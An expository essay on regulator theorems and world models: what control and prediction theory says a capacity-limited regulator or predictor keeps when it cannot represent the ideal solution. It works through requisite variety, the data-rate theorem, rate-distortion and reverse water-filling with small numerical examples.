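# Capacity limits and partial world models: what a network keeps when it cannot represent the optimal solution

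## The ideal solution, and what it means to be too small for it

A regulator is a system, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower, that chooses actions in response to disturbances to keep an outcome good. A world model is internal information that can be used to predict the consequences of actions or future observations. Since 1970, a series of theorems has shown that, under stated conditions, the best possible regulator or predictor must carry a world model. Brains and artificial neural networks both regulate and predict, but the theorems apply to them directly only if they are optimal and meet those conditions.

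The theorems concern ideal systems, which have enough capacity to represent the optimal solution. But a real network has a fixed number of weights, a fixed width and a fixed amount of computing time, and these are too limited to model the whole world. It may learn a partial world model, accurate for some states, actions or variables and absent or wrong for others. It may also learn something that barely resembles the ideal solution. Telling which of these has happened requires a fairly exact idea of what the ideal solution is.

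### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known of the theorems comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates regulation with a hunter firing at a pheasant. The disturbances are the bird's angle of flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. The system S is all the dynamics of the bird and gun outside the hunter's brain, and the regulator R is the relevant variables inside the brain. S and R together determine the outcome Z. Regulation succeeds if the shot hits the bird whatever the disturbances.

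For the proof, they switched to measuring success by the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits: H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. A regulator is optimal in this sense if no other regulator makes H(Z) smaller. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, not how good it is, so a heating system that always keeps a bedroom at 50°C gets a perfect score even though the room is far too hot.

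The main step in the proof is a lemma that a regulator is not optimal if, in the same state of S, it sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers entropy, so some other regulator does better. For example, suppose half the nights are cold and a heater comes on at random on half of those. The bedroom is warm three nights in four, and the outcome has 0.81 bits of entropy. If the heater comes on every cold night, the bedroom is always warm and the entropy is zero.

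So an optimal regulator produces one outcome for each state of the system. It could still pick at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Their theorem is therefore that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state, R = h(S).

This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby call R a model of S because R's events are S's events passed through the mapping h, but h can be almost anything. It is the identity if the best action is to copy the state, but if one action is best in every state, h is a constant and the "model" contains no information about the system. The proof also gives the regulator the true state S as its input, so the regulator never has to infer anything. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the paper's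 title and summary "the most misleading" Wentworth had seen on a mathematics paper. That is harsh but has some basis, because the summary concludes that the living brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts in full the strong reading, that regulation requires an internal model, and credits a thermostat with a model of room temperature, although it rejects attempts to derive machine consciousness from the theorem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the slogan true by weakening what counts as a model. They proved that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as sensory input comes in. The result covers even a doorstop, which has a single internal state, so the observer can attribute only one unchanging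 belief to it, roughly that the world is in one of the states from which things will go on being fine. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that this model is trivial. Under the same theorem, an observer could attribute a rich model to a detective eliminating suspects.

### When a summary has to be a posterior

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two stages. The first stage gives the regulator an observation X in place of the true state, and changes the goal from low entropy to high expected utility. The best action then depends on the posterior over S, which is the probability distribution over the system's states given X. Two observations that lead to the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation acts the same way on both. It behaves as if it had computed the posterior and discarded X. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends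 this result to regulators that minimise entropy. It also points out that such results constrain the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs but not its internal structure. This applies to the 1970 theorem too, and a lookup table from observations to actions would satisfy all of these results.

The second stage reaches the inside, by forcing information through a bottleneck.

1. The regulator observes X, which carries information about the system's state S.
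2. It stores a summary M of X. From here on it has no access to X itself.
3. A second input Y arrives and determines which game the regulator is playing, that is, how actions and states combine into outcomes.
4. The regulator acts on the basis of M and Y.

An example shows why the variety of games matters. Let X be the look of the sky in the morning, and S whether it rains in the afternoon. If the only decision is whether to take an umbrella, and an umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain exceeds 30 percent, then M need only record whether the chance exceeds 30 percent. Mornings with a 40 percent chance and mornings with a 60 percent chance lead to the same action, so M can store them as the same state. Now suppose that at noon somebody offers a bet on rain, at odds not known in advance. At even odds, one should bet on rain after the 60 percent morning but not after the 40 percent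 one, so M now has to distinguish them. If the bet can come at any odds, then for any two different probabilities there is a bet whose break-even point falls between them, so M has to store the probability itself.

The general proof compares two observations. If they give different posteriors, and the set of games is rich enough, at least one game requires different play after each, so an optimal regulator must store different summaries. If they give the same posterior, no game requires different play after them, so a memory that stores as little as possible must store the same summary for both. M therefore distinguishes exactly the observations that the posterior distinguishes, which makes it the posterior up to a relabelling.

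The usual way to measure "as little as possible" is with mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left in X once Y is known. Learning whether a fair die shows an even number cuts the uncertainty about the roll from log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

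Wentworth lists four conditions for the result. First, the regulator makes optimal decisions. Second, information arrives in more than one instalment and must be stored until the decision. Third, storage is penalised, so the regulator keeps the minimum compatible with optimal play. Fourth, the later input can select among enough games. The third condition differs from a capacity limit because it penalises unnecessary storage among regulators that already play optimally, which presupposes that the posterior fits in memory. If the posterior needs ten bits and the memory has six, no regulator satisfies the first condition, and the theorem implies nothing about what the six bits contain.

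*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* criticizes the condition on games. It argues that a regulator needs to model only what affects its utility, because an agent that can work out the value of each course of action can choose well without any description of how the environment evolves. Wentworth endorsed this as a criticism of the 1970 theorem and, at least somewhat, of the repaired one. The two positions are close, since everything about the state eventually affects utility if the set of games is rich enough. Whether it is rich enough depends on the task, and for most tasks it is not.

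Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Nayebi points out that older results in control theory show that an optimal controller *can* work from beliefs about the hidden state, not that it must. Nayebi's theorems build on work by Richens and colleagues on recovering a world model from an agent's choices. They show that an agent must use such beliefs if it has low average regret (the gap between its performance and that of the best possible policy) over a family of prediction tasks. The same proviso applies here, that an agent need not distinguish states that its goals never test.

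### Belief states and causal states

Wentworth's regulator observes once, but most systems observe continually, so their posterior changes as observations arrive. This changing posterior is called the belief state, and it is the probability distribution over hidden states of the world, given everything observed so far. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden state is its position in this cycle. An observer who knows the cycle but not the position starts with a probability of 1/3 on each position. If the first symbol is a 1, it was the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the random bit with probability 1/3. If the second symbol is also a 1, the source must have emitted the fixed 1 and then a random 1, so the observer knows that a 0 comes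 next.

The general update rule is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). Here η is the row of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities that the source emits the symbol x while moving from one hidden state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾, so dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

A belief state holds more information than a forecast of the next symbol. The chance that the next symbol is a 0 is one half both at the very start and after the observer has seen 0 and then 1. But in the second case the observer also knows that the next symbol is the random bit and that a 0 must follow it, which the observer doesn't know at the start. A system that stored only its next-symbol forecast would treat the two situations as the same and predict less accurately one step later.

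Belief states require a description of the hidden states. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define states using only the observations. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. In the example, the histories 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0 belong to the same causal state because after either one a 0 is certain and the cycle starts again. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states are the unique smallest memory, again up to relabelling, that predicts as well as the whole past. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, has since connected this theory with Conant and Ashby's paper.

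The size of that memory is the entropy of the causal states. Once an observer knows its position in the cycle, the example has three equally likely causal states, so perfect prediction requires log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of memory. A one-bit memory is too small.

### Five ways to be too small

One bit of memory is one kind of capacity limit. There are at least four others, and a system can have ample capacity in one respect and too little in another.

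Live information per step is the number of bits about the current disturbance that reach the regulator before it has to act. A driver in fog has little of it, no matter how good their memory is. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies Shannon's theorem on noisy channels to regulation, where it means that the rate of information needed to suppress the disturbances cannot exceed the capacity of the channel that delivers it.

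Memory is what a system carries from one step to the next, like Wentworth's M. Training fixes the knowledge stored in the weights, which then stays the same from one input to the next. Shai and colleagues distinguish learning how a source works from working out which state it is in now. In the 0-1-random cycle, the weights store the rule "0, then 1, then a random bit", and memory stores the current position. A network could run out of room for either while having plenty for the other.

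Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a source with three hidden states. Using linear regression, they found belief states in its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The belief states lay in a two-dimensional plane, arranged much as theory predicts, which is strong evidence that training can produce the ideal memory. But the network's width, the number of dimensions in its vector of activations at a given layer, was 64, and the task needs only two. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a network with too few dimensions would do.

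The last limit is computation, the number of operations a system can perform before it must answer. It does not follow from the other limits. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a program can be short while the time and storage needed to run it grow without bound. For example, a few lines of code can compute any digit of π, but reaching the trillionth digit still takes a great deal of computation. Similarly, a network may store all the facts an answer depends on but be unable to perform enough operations to combine them in time.

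### Two bits in a one-bit memory

In the smallest useful example of a system too small for its ideal solution, the world consists of two fair coin tosses, with results A and B, each 0 or 1. The system sees both results but can store only one bit. Later it will have to report either A, with probability q, or B, with probability 1 − q, and it does not know which when it stores the bit.

In Wentworth's terms, the observation X and the state S are both the pair (A, B), and Y is the choice of question. Any two of the four possible pairs differ in A or in B, so at least one of the two questions always separates them, and the set of games is rich enough. The ideal memory holds the whole pair, which takes two bits, but this system's memory holds only one bit.

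Information theorists call this task a random access code. *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) describes it as encoding a long message in fewer bits so that a receiver can recover any one of the original bits with some probability. In *Biased Random Access Codes*, Pereira Alves, Gigena and Kaniewski (2023) worked out the version in which the receiver is more likely to be asked for some bits than others.

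One obvious policy is to store A. The system then answers questions about A correctly and guesses on questions about B, so its success rate is q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

A less obvious policy is to store "A and B", a bit that is 1 only if both tosses came up 1. The stored bit is 1 a quarter of the time, and the system can then answer either question correctly. The rest of the time it is 0, which leaves three equally likely pairs: (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). Each toss is 0 in two of the three pairs, so answering 0 to either question succeeds with probability 2/3. The overall probability of success is 1/4 + (3/4)(2/3) = 0.75 for either question, so it doesn't depend on q.

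| Stored bit | Correct on A | Correct on B | Success at q = 0.7 | Success at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| whether A equals B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that counting bits can be misleading. Knowing whether A equals B gives a full bit of information about the world but doesn't help answer either question.

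At q = 0.7, storing A is the best option. The formula of Pereira Alves and colleagues confirms that no one-bit code does better than (1 + q)/2 when q is at least one half. The best small system is therefore also easy to describe. Its partial world model stores A perfectly and B not at all.

At q = 0.5, storing A and storing "A and B" tie. There are sixteen ways to assign a stored bit to the four pairs, and *Foundations of quantum theory and quantum information applications* reports that checking them all gives a best success rate of 3/4. Going through the sixteen by hand shows that twelve reach it. Four of these store A, B, or the negation of one of them, and the other eight assign one bit value to a single pair and the other value to the remaining three. We therefore can't tell what a system has stored just from knowing that it performs optimally here.

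A further criterion could break the tie, but the winner depends on the criterion chosen. "A and B" has an entropy of only 0.81 bits, so it ranks above A under a rule that favours stored bits with lower entropy. Scoring the system by the worse of its two success rates also favours "A and B", at every q. Rate-distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits needed to keep the average error below a set level, handles such trade-offs in general.

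A mixed code can also do better than storing a single bit. Suppose there are three fair bits, and the question is equally likely to be about any of them. Storing one bit gives the right answer with probability 2/3, while storing the majority value of the three gives it with probability 3/4. Pereira Alves and colleagues proved that the best one-bit code is always a weighted majority vote over the bits it takes into account. They add that the best code sometimes ignores certain bits, and that there seems to be no way to know which ones without comparing all the options.

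### The argument under test

To get from theorems about ideal systems to a claim about trained networks, one has to argue roughly as follows.

1. Training selects for low loss: among the networks it could produce, it favours those that make smaller errors on the training task.
2. Capacity binds. The ideal solution does not fit, in at least one of the five senses above.
3. Training comes near the best solution that does fit.
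4. That solution is a part of the ideal one, or a coarse version of it.

If all four hold, a trained network contains a partial or coarse world model, and someone who knows the ideal solution and the network's capacity has a fair idea of what to look for inside it.

Whether capacity binds depends on both the task and the machine, and the premise that it does would be false if the system above had a second bit of memory. The third premise is stronger than the first. At q = 0.7, training might lower the error steadily but settle on "A and B", which is ten percentage points worse than the best available code. The fourth premise is about what optimal solutions look like under a limit, not about training, so one could settle it for a given task with pencil and paper.

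The premise also needs to be more precise before anyone can test it. "Store A" is clearly a part of the ideal memory. "A and B" is a coarse version, because it keeps one of the four pairs separate and merges the other three. But by that standard, "whether A equals B" and any other bit computed from the pair are coarse versions too. The premise excludes something only if "coarse" means that the merged states are alike in a way that matters to the task, such as requiring similar actions or leading to similar futures.

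## How much a regulator must know about the system it controls

For some systems, control theorists can derive exactly which information the best regulator keeps when it cannot keep all of it. They limit how much information the regulator can get at each step while it runs.

### Requisite variety

The oldest result of this kind is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s, well before his theorem with Conant. Suppose a security camera should point north. A gust turns it clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with equal probability, and a motor can then either do nothing or turn it back by 90 degrees.

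| Gust turns the camera by | Motor does nothing | Motor turns it back 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | north | west |
| 90° | east | north |
| 180° | south | east |
| 270° | west | south |

With these two responses, the best policy is to turn the camera back after a gust of 90 or 270 degrees and otherwise leave it alone. The camera then points north half the time and south half the time. The gust has 2 bits of entropy and the motor's choice has 1 bit, so 1 bit is left over in the outcome.

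In general, for a disturbance D, a response R and an outcome Z, the law is

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

For a fixed response, each gust leads to a different direction, so the direction is exactly as uncertain as the gust, and H(Z|R) = H(D|R). H(Z|R) is at most H(Z), because knowing the response cannot raise the average uncertainty about the direction. H(D|R) equals H(D) − I(D;R) by the definition of mutual information. Since a response cannot carry more information than its entropy, I(D;R) is at most H(R), and therefore H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

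Popular versions of the law include only H(R), the range of responses, but the middle term, I(D;R), sets a stricter limit. A motor that can make all four turns has plenty of variety, but without a sensor, I(D;R) is zero and the camera still ends up pointing in a random direction.

The proof assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Suppose the motor could also turn the camera until it hits a metal stop at north. That response gives "north" in every row, so the assumption fails and the regulator needs no information. In this case, Conant and Ashby's "model" is a constant.

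### What feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a bound that covers both the motor and the metal stop. They distinguish open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system's state, from closed-loop control, which measures the state first. If X is the state and C is the controller's setting, which determines its action, then the entropy that closed-loop control can remove satisfies

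ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Their simplest example is a system with a single random bit and a controller that can either leave the bit alone or flip it. Neither action makes a fair bit less random, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller with a perfect sensor can flip every 1 to a 0, which removes the whole bit of entropy. A sensor that is right 89 percent of the time supplies only half a bit of information. A controller that acts on its readings leaves the system in state 1 in 11 percent of cases, so half a bit of entropy remains. Like the metal stop, a controller that could reset the bit to 0 would need no sensor.

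A short proof groups the cases by the controller's action. The state's entropy within a group is H(X|C) on average, and the action itself can remove at most ΔH_open of it. The rest of the reduction is H(X) − H(X|C), which is I(X;C).

This argument requires ΔH_open to be the most entropy that a fixed action can remove from *any* starting distribution, not just from the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four bins. One lever moves a ball in bin 1 or 2 to bin 1 and leaves a ball in bin 3 or 4 where it is. Another moves a ball in bin 3 or 4 to bin 1, a ball in bin 1 to bin 3, and a ball in bin 2 to bin 4. Pulling either lever without knowing where the ball is lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller with one bit of information, enough to tell whether the ball is in the first two bins or the last two, can put it in bin 1 every time and remove both bits. One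 bit of information can therefore remove more than one extra bit of entropy compared with blind control from the same start. The bound still holds because the first lever removes a full bit when the ball is equally likely to be in bin 1 or 2, so ΔH_open is 1 bit.

An outcome can have low entropy and still be bad, as the bedroom at a steady 50°C showed. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to general convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

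Touchette and Lloyd also applied their bound to chaotic systems, where uncertainty grows by itself. In the logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ), small errors double at each step on average when r = 4. If every available action stretches errors by a factor of at least 2^λ, a controller must gather at least λ bits per step to stop its uncertainty from growing. For linear systems, this idea gives an exact threshold.

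### The data-rate theorem

A linear system changes according to xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + vₜ, where x is the state, u the control action and v random noise. Without control or noise, the system multiplies its state along certain directions, called modes, by fixed factors, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix A. A mode with an eigenvalue of 2 is unstable because any deviation doubles at each step, while a deviation in a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.5 shrinks toward zero.

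Suppose a sensor sends its measurements to the controller over a channel with a rate of R bits per step. The data-rate theorem is that some controller can keep the system stable if, and only if,

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the unstable eigenvalues. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, trace its history. After early work on systems with a single variable, Tatikonda and Mitter extended the condition to systems with many variables and bounded noise. Nair and Evans then showed that the same rate is necessary and sufficient for keeping the mean-square deviation bounded when the noise is unbounded.

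A single mode with eigenvalue 2 shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the controller knows the state to within an interval of width w. One step later, the interval has doubled and noise has added a width d, making it 2w + d. A one-bit message can halve this to w + d/2, which is still wider than w, so the uncertainty grows at every step without bound. A two-bit message can cut it to w/2 + d/4, and over repeated steps the width settles at d/2. The threshold is log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step, and the rate must exceed it because of the noise.

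Now take a system with three modes and eigenvalues 4, 2 and 0.5.

- The first mode quadruples its deviation at each step and needs more than log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- The second doubles it and needs more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- The third halves it and needs none. If each step adds noise of at most 1 unit, this mode never settles further than 2 units from its target, even if nobody measures it.

The system as a whole therefore needs more than 3 bits per step. Two bits are not enough, even though the volume of uncertainty grows by a factor of only 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4, because the shrinking of the third mode doesn't make the other two any easier to track.

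A regulator that receives 3.1 bits per step can keep the whole system stable without any information about the third mode. We can predict from the eigenvalues which part of the state it does not need to know. This supports the claim that a bounded solution can be a recognisable part of the ideal one, which would track all three modes.

Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015) point out in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* that researchers who defined the data rate in quite different ways all arrived at the same threshold.

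Kostina and Hassibi's theorem limits only the channel, and lets both the sensor's encoder and the controller remember everything they have observed. A quantiser that always divides the same range into the same intervals eventually fails under unbounded noise, however many intervals it has, because some disturbance will push the state far outside that range. Working schemes widen their intervals when the state is far from its target and narrow them when it is close, so the receiver must use its memory to track the current scale and decode each message.

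For a nonlinear system, the eigenvalues of its linear approximation at an equilibrium point give the minimum rate needed to stabilise it there. In a linear system, one formula covers keeping the system near a point, keeping it inside a region, and stabilising it from any start. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that these are fundamentally different problems when the system is nonlinear.

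### Low cost takes more than stability

Stability is a weak demand. A camera that swings within 40 degrees of its target for ever is stable and might be useless. A common stronger demand is a low quadratic cost, which adds up the squares of the deviations and, in general, of the control actions too. Kostina and Hassibi studied the fewest bits per step compatible with a given cost. For one mode with eigenvalue a, Gaussian noise of variance 1, and a cost b equal to the mean-square deviation, their formula reduces to

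R(b) = log₂|a| + ½ log₂(b / (b − 1)),

or zero if this is negative. The cost can never fall below 1, because each disturbance arrives before the controller can react to it. As b grows, the second term vanishes and leaves the data-rate theorem. As b approaches 1, the second term grows without limit.

The formula gives the following numbers of bits per step for the three modes above, with a separate control for each mode. The numbers in the first row are thresholds that the rate must exceed.

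| Target cost per mode | Eigenvalue 4 | Eigenvalue 2 | Eigenvalue 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any finite cost | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.33 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1.10 | 3.73 | 2.73 | 0.73 | 7.19 |
| 1.01 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 2.33 | 11.99 |

The third mode has a cost of 4/3 if nobody controls it, so it needs bits only when the target is lower than that. Setting equal targets is also the best way to divide the bits here, since modes at the same cost gain equally from a little more information, whatever their eigenvalues. The best regulator for this system therefore ignores the third mode until the regulator's rate passes 5 bits per step, and then starts to measure it. A similar threshold in data compression is called reverse water-filling.

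What a regulator can ignore depends on the goal as well as on the system. The third mode gets 10 percent of the bits at a target of 1.10 and 19 percent at 1.01, and its share approaches a third as the target approaches the minimum. The data-rate theorem permits a regulator to drop every stable mode, but a regulator with a demanding enough target keeps at least one of them.

These rates are lower bounds, but practical codes come close to them. Kostina and Hassibi describe one that transmits only the difference between the controller's predicted state and the true state. In one of their examples, it stays within half a nat (about 0.7 bits) of the bound. They note that raising the rate in this example from 1 to 3 nats (about 1.4 to 4.3 bits) greatly improves the controller's performance, but raising it further helps very little.

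Tanaka and colleagues worked out what the most economical controller looks like when the noise is Gaussian and the cost quadratic. It has three parts:

1. A "virtual sensor" takes certain combinations of the state variables and deliberately adds noise to them.
2. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a linear system with Gaussian noise, computes the best estimate of the state from these degraded measurements.
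3. The controller acts as if the estimate were the true state.

The control objective determines what the sensor measures. An algorithm calculates how much an error in each direction of the state would worsen performance through the actions it leads to, and chooses the measurements accordingly. It may choose fewer measurements than the state has dimensions, or none.

The bounded controller is the ideal controller with a worse sensor, because the Kalman filter still computes an exact belief state from the measurements it gets. This depends on linear dynamics, Gaussian noise, and a filter with as much memory and computing time as it needs.

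When memory is limited too, working out the state and choosing the action are no longer separate problems. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents with a limit on the information that flows from their sensors and memory to their actions and memory updates. Such an agent cannot use information it does not attend to, and has no reason to attend to information it does not use. It can therefore get stuck with perception and action that are each optimal given the other, even though a different pair would do better. Fox found many such local optima, and also cases in which the best policy alternates periodically instead of staying fixed. The local optima are a problem for the premise that training comes near the best solution that fits, because a method that improves perception and action in turn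 could stop at any of them.

### Live information and stored knowledge

All of these bounds measure information about the system's current state, but not what the controller's designer knows about how the system works. In Kostina and Hassibi's code, the controller can predict the next state only because someone has given it the matrices A and B.

The data-rate theorem can give the same minimum rate for two systems that need different controllers. Suppose two systems each have a single mode with eigenvalue 2, but a positive control action pushes the state up in one and down in the other. Both need more than 1 bit per step, but a controller built for the first will drive the second away from its target faster than it would move with no control. Control theorists treat uncertainty about the dynamics as a further problem, which is the subject of *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear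 systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014).

An older theorem, the internal model principle, does concern what a controller stores. As Ruffini (2025) summarises it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a controller can cancel a given class of outside signals perfectly and robustly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a constant disturbance it needs an integrator, which adds up past errors, and to cancel a sine wave it needs an oscillator of the same frequency. This copy is also a partial world model, because it covers the outside signals but not the system under control. The sharpest version of the theorem applies to linear systems and assumes perfect regulation, so it implies nothing about a controller whose regulation is slightly imperfect.

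### Regulation as compression

Ruffini proposes measuring stored knowledge without assuming linearity, probabilities or perfection. The world W and the regulator R are computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps while W prints a string of bits, the readout x. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is small for a string of a million zeros and about a million bits for almost any sequence of a million coin tosses.

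In this theory, a regulator is good if the readout is simpler with the regulator on than with its signal fixed at zero. The gap Δ is the difference between the two complexities. The regulator contains a model of the world if M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R) is positive, which means that describing the programs W and R together takes fewer bits than describing them separately.

Ruffini gives each pair of programs, a world and a regulator, a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of its description. The main theorem is that, once the readout is known, the probability of any particular pair is at most C · 2^(M − Δ), where M is the overlap between the two programs, Δ is the gap, and C is a constant. The bound holds because a world with a complex unregulated readout must be a long program, which has a low prior probability, and only an overlap with the regulator can shorten the joint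 description. If the gap is 30 bits and the overlap is 10, the pair's probability is at most C times one in a million.

The theorem bounds the probability of each pair separately, and there can be exponentially many pairs, so it does not support Ruffini's conclusion that a large gap makes a small overlap exponentially unlikely. For example, suppose a world prints a million random bits unless the regulator sends it a 1, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that always sends a 1 achieves a gap of about a million bits. Yet its overlap with the world is tiny, since M cannot be much larger than the regulator's program, which is one line long. There are about 2^1,000,000 such worlds, one for each random string, and each has a probability of very roughly 2^−1,000,000. Their combined share of the probability therefore does not shrink as the string gets longer.

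The proof breaks down at the same point. It allows the number of programs that print x to double with each extra bit of length, while the weight of each program halves. These effects cancel, so the bound stays constant as length increases. A regulator that presses a mute button can therefore pass the test as easily as one that models the noise.

The gap is also hard to measure, because no algorithm can compute K for every string. Ruffini suggests using the output length of an ordinary compression program, which gives an upper bound on K. But the difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true gap. For example, a few lines of code can generate the digits of π, but an ordinary compression program shrinks them no more than it would random digits. Silencing a world that prints those digits would therefore produce a large measured gap, even though the true gap is almost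 zero.

The definition of a model is also permissive. The published version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), says an on/off thermostat has a "very compressed model" of the room, the heater and the weather. But the theory determines M only up to a logarithmic error term, which could easily be larger than the few bits a thermostat might share with a house.

One of Ruffini's results does show that a regulator must store a model, and it doesn't rely on probabilities. If the regulator can be worked out from the world and the readout, then M is at least K(R) − K(x), up to small terms. Suppose the world has a fixed random string of a million bits and flips the n-th bit whenever the regulator's n-th signal is a 1. To make the readout all zeros, the regulator must send the same string. Without a sensor, it must have the whole string in its program, so M is about a million bits. If a sensor delivers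 each bit just before the regulator has to respond, a program that copies its input works equally well and stores almost nothing.

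## What a predictor drops when its memory is limited

A sensor can measure the current disturbance, but a predictor can't observe the past again, so it has to store whatever it will need later. If its memory is too small to represent the causal states, it has to lose some of that information. Information theory gives a general account of what the best small memory loses.

### The fewest bits for a given error

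Let X be what a system observes and M what it stores. A distortion measure d(x, m) sets the cost of relying on the memory m when the truth is x. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced the rate-distortion function, which gives the fewest bits that keep the average cost at or below a level D:

R(D) = min I(X;M), taken over all memories whose average d(X,M) is at most D.

For a Gaussian quantity with variance σ² and an allowed mean squared error D, the rate-distortion function is R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) when D is less than σ², and zero otherwise. With r bits, the error is σ² · 2^(−2r), so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter.

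Suppose a gardener's logger records the daily temperature outdoors, in a greenhouse and in a cellar. The deviations from the seasonal averages are Gaussian and, for simplicity, independent. Their variances are 16, 4 and 1, so typical deviations are 4, 2 and 1 degrees. The logger has a fixed number of bits per day and must minimize the total squared error.

Moving a small fraction of a bit from one temperature to another helps if it lowers the error at the second more than it raises the error at the first. In the best split no such move helps, so an extra fraction of a bit must reduce the error by the same amount for every temperature that has any bits, and by no more than that for a temperature with none. This gives the marginal-value rule, which assigns the next unit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. In the Gaussian case, the error D falls at a rate of (2 ln 2)D per bit, so the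 next fraction of a bit should always go to the temperature with the largest remaining error.

The outdoor temperature therefore gets the whole first bit, which reduces its error from 16 to 4. That equals the greenhouse's error, so the two share the second bit equally, which halves both errors to 2. The cellar gets nothing until the other two errors fall to 1, which takes 3 bits in total.

| Budget (bits) | Outdoors | Greenhouse | Cellar | Errors | Total error |
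|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4, 4, 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 each | 0.75 |

With 2 bits, the log records the outdoor and greenhouse temperatures imprecisely, with a typical error of 1.4 degrees in each. It records nothing about the cellar, so a reader can only assume the seasonal average there. Other ways of dividing the bits give a larger total error. Using both bits for the outdoor temperature gives a total error of 6, and dividing them equally among the three temperatures gives about 8.3.

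Engineers call this method reverse water-filling. A lecture from Linköping University derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. Every component gets the same error λ, unless its variance is below λ, in which case it gets no bits and its error equals its variance. If the components are correlated, TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* recommends first rotating them into uncorrelated combinations. For example, if the outdoor and greenhouse temperatures rise and fall together, the log should store their common movement and might drop the difference between them. A limited memory can therefore lose a combination of variables while keeping some information about each one.

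All of this depends on the distortion measure. If squared errors in the cellar counted 25 times as much, perhaps because the gardener stores seed potatoes there, the cellar would have an effective variance of 25 and get the first bits.

The numbers in the table are also limits that codes approach by compressing many days together. One bit about a single day, such as "warmer than average", leaves an outdoor error of 5.8 instead of 4.

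The marginal-value rule works only if returns diminish. They always do for the rate-distortion function, because a coder can use one code part of the time and another the rest, and so reach any average of the two. They may not for a small memory used only once. For example, if a lock has a four-digit code and allows one attempt, each digit remembered makes success ten times as likely, so the fourth raises the chance of success far more than the first. A system that allocated its capacity one digit at a time, always to whatever gave the largest immediate gain, might never store any of the code.

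### Compressing the past to predict the future

A predictor doesn't need to reconstruct the past, so squared error is the wrong cost. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, compared forecasts instead. Their cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution P over futures, given the whole history, and the distribution Q that the memory supports:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q).

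The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the forecast from the full history and the forecast from memory is zero if the two agree. If the next symbol is certain to be 0 but the forecast from memory gives even odds, the divergence is 1 bit. Averaged over histories, it equals the information about the future that the memory has lost.

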